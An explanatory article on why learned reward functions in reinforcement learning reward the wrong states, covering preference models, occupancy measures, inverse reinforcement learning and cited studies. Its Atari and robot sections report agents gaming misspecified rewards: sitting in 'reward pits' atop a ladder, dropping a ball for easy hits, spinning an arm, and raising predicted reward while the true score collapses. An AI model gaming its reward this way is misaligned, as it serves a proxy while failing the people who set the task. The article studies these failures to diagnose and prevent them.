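# Learned reward functions that reward the wrong states, and how state-visitation analysis finds them

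## What is a learned reward function, and when is it wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal, the reward. The reward function is the rule that sets the reward. For a board game, the rule can simply give 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For folding a cloth or summarising an article, nobody knows how to write a good rule, so engineers estimate one from data, such as people's judgements of which of two attempts is better. This estimate is called a learned reward function, and like other estimates it has errors. Some of these errors reward the agent for being in a state that is not the goal, and an agent trained on such a reward may settle in that state and never finish the task. State-visitation analysis looks for this fault by recording which states an agent spends its time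 in.

### States, policies and returns

We can introduce the terms with a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts in cell 0, and at each time step it can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay put. At every step, it receives the reward for the cell it is in. The reward is 1 in cell 6, the goal, and 0 in every other cell. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

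A *state* $s$ is a full description of the situation at one time step, which in the corridor is just the number of the cell. An *action* $a$ is one of the moves open to the agent. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so "always step right" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin". The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

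$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight as they get further away in time. In the corridor, $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as the same reward now. The sum runs to infinity even though episodes end. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual convention that after the last step the agent stays forever in a terminal state where the reward is 0.

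The *value function* is the return that a policy can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

A close relative, $Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^\pi(s')]$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, lands in some next state $s'$, and follows the policy from there. The difference between the two is the *advantage*:

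$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than what the policy expects from that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. Its advantages are never above zero, because a policy that took an action with a positive advantage would do better. The best action in each state has an advantage of exactly zero. Under the corridor's true reward, stepping right from cell 2 is such an action, while waiting there for one step has a slightly negative advantage because the delay reduces the value by 1%.

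### Where learned rewards come from

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose using a reward model to capture what to achieve and reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. In arguing for this approach, they explicitly assume that for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour. For example, few people could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but most people can recognise one.

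Pairwise preferences exploit this most directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair dropped out of the data. An answer took three to five seconds on average. To turn the answers into a reward, the method assumes that the probability of preferring clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ depends on the learned reward $\hat R$ summed over each clip:

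$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat R(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat R(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat R(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by assuming that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ replaces the strength with a score $r_i$ that can be any real number. The probability then depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Chess ratings are used to predict who wins in much the same way, from the gap between two players' points.

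Fitting the model means choosing $\hat R$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match what happened:

$$\text{loss}(\hat R) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, y \log q + (1-y) \log (1-q) \,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of a pair, and the label $y$ is 1 if they chose that clip, 0 if they chose the other and 1/2 for a tie. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the actual choice, so minimising it finds the reward that makes the observed answers most likely. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats this formula, with the same loss, as the standard framework. In *Models of human preference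 for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute its assumption that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it, and argue that people also consider how promising the situation is at the clip's start and end.

Demonstrations are recordings of someone doing the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such recordings to a reward that would explain them. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from, rewritten here in terms of reward where they use cost, the algorithm looks for the $\hat R$ that maximises

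$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\hat R] - \max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R] + H(\pi)\big)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, each expectation is a discounted sum over the run, and $H$ is a bonus for acting randomly. The first term rises when the expert scores well. The second falls when the best rival policy scores badly. So the search favours rewards under which the expert looks good and nobody else does. The price is the recordings themselves, which in robotics often means that a person must push the arm through the motion by hand or drive it by remote control.

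Examples of success require less from the designer than full demonstrations, because they show only the finished task and not how to reach it. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) extended inverse reinforcement learning to the case where the designer has only samples of goal states. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of the idea to a real robot. A user supplied images of the finished task, such as a book standing on a shelf, and a neural network learned to tell them from images the robot collected while practising. The reward was the logarithm of the network's probability that the current image showed success. The robot learned to place books and drape cloth in one to four hours, with the user also answering 25 to 75 yes-or-no questions per run. *Replacing Rewards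 with Examples* (2021) describes such networks as success classifiers, which separate successful outcomes from random states, and offers a method that skips the reward and learns a value function directly from the examples. A success classifier has to assign a number to every state between the start and the goal, though its positive examples show only the goal.

### The occupancy measure

All of these methods produce a function that assigns a number to each state or action. What the function does to behaviour depends on how much time the agent spends collecting each number, and the *occupancy measure* makes that exact. It counts how often a policy is in each state, with the same discounting as the return:

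$$\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

If the agent visits a state only at step 3, that state's occupancy is $\gamma^3$. Each additional step $t$ spent there adds $\gamma^t$. The occupancies of all states, including the terminal one, sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) multiply each occupancy by $1-\gamma$ so that the total is 1 and each value can be read as a share of time. Ho and Ermon do not rescale, and the corridor's figures follow their convention because it matches the ordinary return.

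The expected return of a policy from the start, $J(\pi)$, is then a sum over states. Take a reward that depends only on the state and swap the order of the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_s P(s_t = s \mid \pi)\, R(s) = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, R(s)$$

The left-hand side adds up the reward from each step of the run. The right-hand side gets the same total by multiplying each state's reward by the time spent in that state, then summing over states. If the reward also depends on the action, the identity holds with a count for each state-action pair.

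The identity is exact, and it works for any reward function, including a wrong one. Write it out once for the learned reward and once for the true reward, subtract, and the result is

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,\big[\hat R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Errors contribute to this gap only in states the policy visits, and even a small error can contribute a lot in a state where the agent spends most of its time.

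Ho and Ermon build on an older result that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, so a policy can be recovered from its occupancies. Dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the total occupancy of its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action in that state. A set of numbers is a valid occupancy measure only if each state's occupancy equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow of arrivals. Logs from a finite number of runs give only estimates of these occupancies and probabilities.

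### Which differences matter

The *true reward* is the function that expresses what the designer wants. Usually nobody has written it down, which is why people learn a reward function instead. A learned reward rarely matches the true one exactly, and it doesn't need to. Doubling the true reward everywhere changes its values, but it also doubles every policy's return, so the best policy is still the best. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show that the distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to how similarly they rank policies. A reward and a large multiple of it are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close but rank them in opposite order.

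They also cite a proof that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if the first can be turned into the second by a combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states. Shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. This doesn't change which policies are optimal. Redistribution moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

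Agreement about every policy is a lot to ask if only the best one will run. *Reward misspecification* therefore means, from here on, a difference between the learned and the true reward that changes which behaviour is best. Skalse and colleagues give the precise condition for avoiding it: there must be some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\hat R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

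for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under the true reward. $\Psi$ plays the part of the learned reward's own value function. In terms of advantage, the learned reward has to give zero to the truly best actions and something negative to all the rest. The definition is a lenient one, as they acknowledge, since training in practice often stops short of the optimum, and then it matters how the second-best policies rank as well.

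A learned reward function can be wrong even if it differs from the true one only by a constant added at every step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem because preferences between clips of the same length cannot determine the constant. Adding $c$ to every step raises both sums equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. In a task that never ends this is harmless, because every policy gains the same $c/(1-\gamma)$. In a task that can end, a positive constant rewards the agent for each step it delays finishing, and a negative one encourages it to end the episode as soon as it can, by any exit. To determine the constant, Knox and colleagues include clips that continue past the end of the episode, with zero reward there, but they found that some bias for or against finishing often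 remained. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences can in principle determine the reward of every possible transition, including the constant, but their proof allows unlimited data and comparisons between clips of different lengths, including an empty one. The failure therefore comes more from the format of the data than from the use of preferences.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines misspecification by the size of the error, averaging the absolute gap $|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|$ over the states and actions that a policy visits. Weighting by visits is sensible, given the identity above, and the average may work well as a training objective to minimize. But it is a poor test of whether a reward is wrong, because a learned reward that is exactly twice the true one would fail it badly, even though both rank policies the same way.

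Low error on a test set is no proof of safety either. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study rewards that are accurate on the data and still produce a bad policy. They measure the damage as *regret*, the true return that the policy gives up, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A low enough average error does guarantee low regret. How low depends on the rarest pair of state and action in the data, and Lukas, in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, the first author's summary for the web forum LessWrong, gives the bound:

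$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\, J_R}{\text{range}\, R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average error as a fraction of the reward's range, $D$ is the distribution of the data and $L$ is the regret the designer will tolerate. Since returns can span at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of the reward, the first two factors together never exceed 0.71. If the rarest pair makes up a millionth of the data and the designer accepts a regret of 0.1, the error has to stay below about 0.00000007. Few reward models will ever be that accurate, and the bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a better proof could not relax the requirement much. The requirement is this strict because a reward model can be badly wrong about a rare state while its average error barely rises, and reinforcement learning then optimizes for whatever the model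 rewards most. This is a worst-case analysis, and Lukas says that nobody yet knows how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from this problem.

The corridor's learned reward has a small error of this kind. It agrees with the true reward in every cell except cell 4, where it gives 0.05 for each step the agent spends there. The goal still gives 1, twenty times as much, and ends the episode. On data that covered the seven cells evenly, the average error would be about 0.007, which most engineers would accept. But by the identity, the learned return of any policy exceeds its true return by 0.05 times its occupancy of cell 4, and nothing in the layout stops the agent from staying in cell 4 indefinitely.

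## Why do human preferences produce high reward for states that are only on the way to the goal?

The 0.05 in cell 4 of the corridor could easily have come from the people who labelled the data. Suppose someone compares two clips that both start in cell 2. In one the agent walks to cell 4, and in the other it walks back to cell 0. Neither clip contains any true reward, so the standard model predicts that the person will pick each half the time. Most people would pick the walk to cell 4 because it brings the agent closer to the goal. To fit that choice, the learned reward has to be higher for cells 3 and 4 together than for cells 0 and 1 together. The person sensibly judged progress, and it is a mistake to treat that judgement as a report of reward already received.

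### Judging a clip by where it leads

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model of choice with this anticipation built in. The standard model scores a clip by the reward inside it. Theirs scores it by the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the state $s_T$ where the clip ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Both models use the same logistic formula to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. $V$ is the person's estimate of the return still to come, and it may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a treasure. Clip A has a total reward of −1 and heads left, and clip B has a total reward of −2. Under the standard model, people should favour A. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will favour B, but someone who believes the grid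 wraps around, so that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, will favour A. A chess player who cares only about winning will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent's queen is captured, but a reward function that rewards capturing queens would misstate what that player wants.

An engineer can separate $R$ from $V$ by fitting both at once. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair $(R, V)$ reproduces a person's preferences between clips, then $R$ ranks complete futures as the person does. They assume that some reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person prefers a clip exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come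 out on the opposite side of the grid, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The method recovered the same reward from both, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped-return formula exactly, so the test checks the method but provides no evidence about real people.

The evidence from real people is less clear but supports the same conclusion. In Christiano and colleagues' original experiments, the learned rewards already reflected reward that people expected but the agent had not yet received. Knox and colleagues later found that regret, roughly how far a clip falls short of the best possible play, predicts people's choices better than the sum of rewards does. Recent methods assume that value influences preferences. *SP3O* (2026), which trains a policy on preferences without a reward model,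 allows for the possibility that people prefer one of two clips with equal reward because of the value of its last state and action. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses corrections in which a person interrupts a robot and shows it a better way to continue. It turns these corrections into preferences and fits a value function to them instead of the standard reward function.

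### When value is learned as reward

Most reward models still rest on the standard formula. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what that formula produces if people in fact choose by bootstrapped return. Take the shortest possible clips, in which the agent starts in a state $s_0$, takes one action and arrives somewhere. The two clips in a pair share the same $s_0$ but end in different states, $s_1$ and $s_1'$. The person scores the first clip as $R(s_0) + V(s_1)$. The fitted model scores it as $\hat R(s_0) + \hat R(s_1)$, because it counts the reward of the arrival state as part of the clip. The starting state contributes equally to both clips, so it cancels on each side, and the two probabilities of choosing the first clip are

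$$\text{person: } \sigma\big(V(s_1) - V(s_1')\big) \qquad\qquad \text{fitted model: } \sigma\big(\hat R(s_1) - \hat R(s_1')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With enough data, the best fit makes these probabilities equal. Since $\sigma$ never gives the same output for two different inputs, the differences inside the brackets must be equal too. Chaining such pairs together extends the equality to states that no single comparison covers, and the result is

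$$\hat R(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

for every state. The standard method has learned the value function and labelled it a reward.

The theorem holds only under several conditions. Every comparison must be between two single transitions from the same state. A chain of comparisons must connect every pair of states. Marklund and colleagues show that without such a chain, the fit recovers differences in value only within each connected group. People must choose by bootstrapped return with logistic noise, the data must be unlimited, and the reward model must be able to assign any number to any state. The person's beliefs about value do not have to be correct, because the cancellation works for any $V$. The simulated person who believed in passing through walls would therefore lead the standard method to reward the corners of the grid.

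Choices between stepping left, waiting and stepping right connect all seven cells of the corridor. A person with accurate expectations values cell 0 at 0.94, cell 4 at 0.98, cell 5 at 0.99 and the goal at 1. The true reward drops from 1 to 0 one cell short of the goal, while the learned reward drops by 0.01. Under the logistic formula, differences this small leave the person nearly indifferent. From cell 4, they would choose a step forward over a step back 50.5% of the time, so an engineer would need a great many labels to see the pattern. Greater decisiveness has the same effect as a larger reward. If the goal were worth 100, the person would choose the step forward 88% of the time. More labels of the same kind would only bring the learned reward closer to the value function.

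With longer clips, the standard method no longer recovers the value function exactly. Marklund and colleagues say it learns some mixture of reward and value instead, and the corridor shows roughly why. The fitted model has no separate term for where a clip ends, so it has to spread the value of the last state over all the states in the clip. If the data consist of two-step walks in opposite directions, like the pair that starts in cell 2, and the learned reward rises by the same amount from each cell to the next, it rises towards the goal by about 0.006 per cell, compared with about 0.01 for single steps. Real reward inside a clip also influences people's choices, but if a task gives reward only at the end, most clips contain none, and people have only their expectations to choose by. A three-state example in the same paper shows that even a small share of value in the mixture can do harm.

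One way to avoid this problem is to let clips run to the end of the episode, so that the person has no later reward to anticipate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for a related reason. Its simulated labels follow the sum of rewards, which poorly describes how people judge short clips. The drawback is that a single judgment of a long trajectory gives little information about which steps led to it. Another option is to compare only clips that end in the same state, so that $V(s_T)$ cancels. This sped up learning in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, most of all when they multiplied the person's values by up to eight, which would otherwise have made anticipation far outweigh the reward.

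### People give feedback as advice

People also reward progress when they judge one step at a time. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path into a house without trampling the flowers. After each step, people gave feedback on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the feedback around a loop that goes up the path and back through the flowerbed. A reward-maximizing dog should have no reason to walk this loop, but 36 of the 39 people gave it a net positive reward, with an average of +1.20. Since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, they were not counting on the dog being short-sighted.

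The individual patterns of feedback resemble the problem with learned rewards even more closely. Seventeen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the door. Ho and colleagues call this "state training", and a reward-maximising dog could keep collecting reward forever by pacing back and forth. Most of these 17 people understood the task, since 12 had mentioned going to the house when asked about it beforehand. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

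In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, and the dog walked the loop on the last day. The trainers had begun to taper their rewards by then, but 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to three sets of experiments. In the third, people taught actual learning algorithms and could watch them respond. Across all three, people strongly tended to use reward to say "that was correct", and they expected the learner to interpret it that way.

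Feedback also depends on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, some saw a mediocre one that took a detour, and some saw a good one that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 from those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre one, and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. A reward function that depends only on state and action would have to give that step the same value in all three cases.

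MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage under the learner's current policy. People praise a step if it improves on what the learner usually does, even if a better step exists. Their algorithm therefore uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly instead of summing it as reward. A reward model fitted to the same feedback would keep rewarding a mediocre step long after the agent had learned to do better. None of these experiments asked people to compare clips, so they support the account of preferences only indirectly, but they do show that people readily reward a learner for progress toward the goal.

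### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw the consequences in an early large experiment, described in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then practised for 50 million steps with rewards from a reward model, a small neural network fitted to preferences between clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds). The full schedule used 6,800 preference labels, 500 collected at the start and the rest during training. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Even the full schedule covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In most runs, a program compared the clips by their true game score. In others, contractors with no background in reinforcement learning chose between the clips and were told to judge only the outcome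 visible in them.

The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Human labels did better than the program's labels only in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about the same in the rest. Careless mistakes explain part of the shortfall. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect elsewhere. The rest of the shortfall came from what people rewarded. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which did not lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive.

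Ibarz and colleagues had thought that people might do better than the labelling program in games that are hard to explore, because a person can encourage a promising direction before the agent scores any points. People did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but the resulting rewards contained what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating behaviour that led nowhere. The labellers had been told to judge only the visible outcome, but evidently they still rewarded progress. One weakness of the comparison is that each schedule of human labels had only one run per game, while the program's labels had three.

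The best-known example of such a pit comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from this study that climbs to the top rung and stays there indefinitely. They attribute this to value learned as reward, which fits the behaviour well. But they do not specify whether people or the program labelled that agent's clips, and this matters because only people's labels could reflect expectations about what comes next. They also describe an agent in Private Eye that paces left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding and sometimes jumps up and misses. They think the learned reward function rewards almost catching the suspect, which they count as a separate fault.

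Using labels without any anticipation did not prevent the problem. Ibarz and colleagues took the best reward models from runs with the program's labels, froze them, and trained new agents from scratch with them. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning alongside them, and they did far worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Predicted reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed. The researchers attribute this to timing. The learned rewards matched the score well over 1,000 steps but only loosely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. A label for a 25-step clip does not identify the frame that earned the points, so the model can also assign some of the reward to the frames just before it. An agent at the top of a ladder could therefore be receiving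 reward that should come from collecting the key.

The same loopholes appeared while labels were still coming in, but they did not last. Once an agent spent much time on a useless behaviour, clips of it reached the labeller, who marked it down. Reward hacking persisted only when the feedback was frozen, and the researchers concluded that continued human feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. The reward pits, however, formed while people were still labelling. New labels correct a behaviour only if the labeller disapproves of it, and someone who likes to see the agent heading for the key may keep approving.

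### Features that merely accompany success

The frozen models went wrong even though their labels came from the score, so anticipation cannot be the only cause. The data is a second cause, because a reward model can predict every label correctly by relying on a feature that usually accompanies success. This mistake doesn't show up until an agent pursues that feature without the success that usually comes with it.

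Tien, He and colleagues (2022) set out to study this in isolation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their three main tasks used simulated robots: an arm that moves its tip to a target, a robot that feeds a person with a spoon, and one that scratches an itch on a person's arm. They replaced between none and all of a competent policy's actions with random ones, producing 324 runs of widely varying quality. They then compared every run with every other, 52,326 pairs in all, and used the true reward to label each pair. The labels contained no mistakes and no anticipation, and the reward model could observe everything it needed. They then trained agents for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward.

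| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward earned more of it than the successful agent did (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task, for example), so the agents had not failed to learn. The reaching agent folded its arm and spun, because speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data. The feeding agent moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the runs in the data approached the mouth from the front, so rewarding movement further in that direction fitted the labels about as well as rewarding closeness to the mouth, and the model had learned to reward the direction.

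More data helped in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 6% to 60%, but in the scratching task only from 0% to 1%. In a fourth task, where a simulated animal has to run and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, more data eliminated the confusion. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task. It could not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on. Removing information about the food, which also matters, cut the feeding agent's success from 97% to 4%. The agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the task was still feasible and the learned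 reward was at fault.

Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. They penalized the agent for straying from the kind of states in the preference data, but a second network had to estimate how far it had strayed, and the agent learned to exploit that network too. They also collected new comparisons during training, in 50 rounds with ten fresh runs each, and the learned reward still failed. Fresh labels did close the loopholes in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who collected them over 500 rounds. The tasks, networks and learning algorithms also differed between the two studies, and it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

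In these robot tasks, the misleading features are hard to guess in advance. For *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks and planted the misleading feature themselves. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stays in place. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water reliably indicates success. But the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else, so a reward model that has learned to reward calm water will reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

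Whether this happens depends partly on chance. Chen and colleagues trained a reward on a fixed collection of runs, repeated each experiment five times, and found that the averages depended mostly on how many of the five rewards relied on the planted feature. In a task with a row of lava to cross, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Their own method averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. It chooses the run whose rank would reveal the most about the reward and sorts it into a single ordered list, comparing it with all the earlier runs. Five repetitions provide only modest statistical evidence, and the method did not help in every task. When the correct door was in the upper wall in 90% of the training runs but could be in any wall during testing, all the methods they tried did poorly.

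## Why do demonstrations and examples of success leave the wrong states rewarded?

Demonstrations and photographs of a finished task contain no scores, so they avoid the confusion between reward and progress. But an expert who does the task well visits only a few of the possible states, and photographs of the finished task show even fewer. The learning algorithm still has to assign a reward to all the other states, and usually many different assignments fit the data equally well.

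### Many rewards explain the same expert

In the corridor, an expert walks straight from cell 0 to cell 6. A reward of 1 at the goal explains this walk, and so does a reward of 2 at the goal or a penalty of 1 for every step before the end. Even a reward of 0 everywhere explains it, because it makes every policy optimal. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this ambiguity the degeneracy of inverse reinforcement learning.

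Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the version that Ho and Ermon start from, narrows the choice with its bonus $H$ for acting randomly. Written with occupancies, its objective is

$$L(\hat R) = \sum_s \rho_E(s)\,\hat R(s) - \max_\pi\Big[\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\,\hat R(s) + H(\pi)\Big]$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. The all-zero reward now scores poorly, because the best policy under it wanders at random and collects the whole bonus.

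To improve the reward, the algorithm needs to know how $L$ changes when the reward of a single state $s$ rises by a small amount $\delta$. The expert's sum rises by $\rho_E(s)\,\delta$. The maximum rises by $\rho_\pi(s)\,\delta$, where $\pi$ is now the policy that attains it. That policy will also adjust to the new reward, but since it was already the best one, a small adjustment makes almost no difference to its score. The slope is therefore

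$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat R(s)} = \rho_E(s) - \rho_\pi(s)$$

and each update moves the reward a small step in that direction. The reward goes up where the expert spends more time than the learner, and down where the learner spends more time than the expert.

This update corrects some errors very well. Suppose the learned reward makes the agent wait in cell 4 forever. The expert passed through cell 4 once, at step 4, so its occupancy there is 0.96, while the waiting agent's is 96. The expert's occupancy minus the agent's is −95, so the algorithm keeps lowering the reward of cell 4 until waiting there no longer earns more reward than walking on.

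In a state that neither the expert nor the learner visits, both occupancies are zero, so the update is zero and the reward keeps its initial value. If a neural network computes the reward, the value may drift as the network adjusts to other states, but no data about the state itself constrain it. In theory, no reachable state has an occupancy of exactly zero, because the bonus for randomness gives the learner a small chance of visiting each one, but the algorithm counts visits over a limited number of runs, and states that are hard to reach don't appear in them.

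Wu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf. Only the leftmost leaf has any true reward, and the expert always goes left. In each round, the algorithm can put a reward of 1 on both the expert's leaf and a random unvisited leaf. The extra reward changes neither the expert's score nor the learner's, so the objective doesn't penalize it. A tree with 20 levels has 1,048,576 leaves, and the learner may have to search most of them to find the spurious reward. Once it does, the update removes that reward, but the next round can put it on a different leaf.

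The tree is a worst case, and Wu and colleagues use it mainly to explain why inverse reinforcement learning needs so much exploration. Their remedy, pessimism, assigns low values to actions that do not appear in the data. In the tree, going right gets a value of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent goes left without searching. This keeps the agent away from the spurious reward but leaves it in the reward function, where another agent trained without pessimism could still find it.

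### Adversarial imitation and the end of the episode

In larger problems, algorithms often replace the explicit visit counts with a neural network called the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. Ho and Ermon's method turns $D$ into a reward, trains the agent on it for a while, then retrains the discriminator on the agent's latest steps. In this approach, called *adversarial imitation*, the agent gets more reward by making its steps harder to tell from the expert's. The ideal discriminator returns the expert's share of the visits, $\rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, so it depends on the same two quantities as the update above.

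The formula that turns $D$ into a reward introduces its own error. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines the common choices. The formula $-\log(1-D)$ never gives a negative reward, and $\log D$ never gives a positive one. By convention, the reward after an episode ends is 0. If every step gives a positive reward, an agent that finishes loses all future reward, however well it imitates the expert. If every step gives a negative reward, an agent can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode in any way. The constant that preference data leave undetermined has the same two effects.

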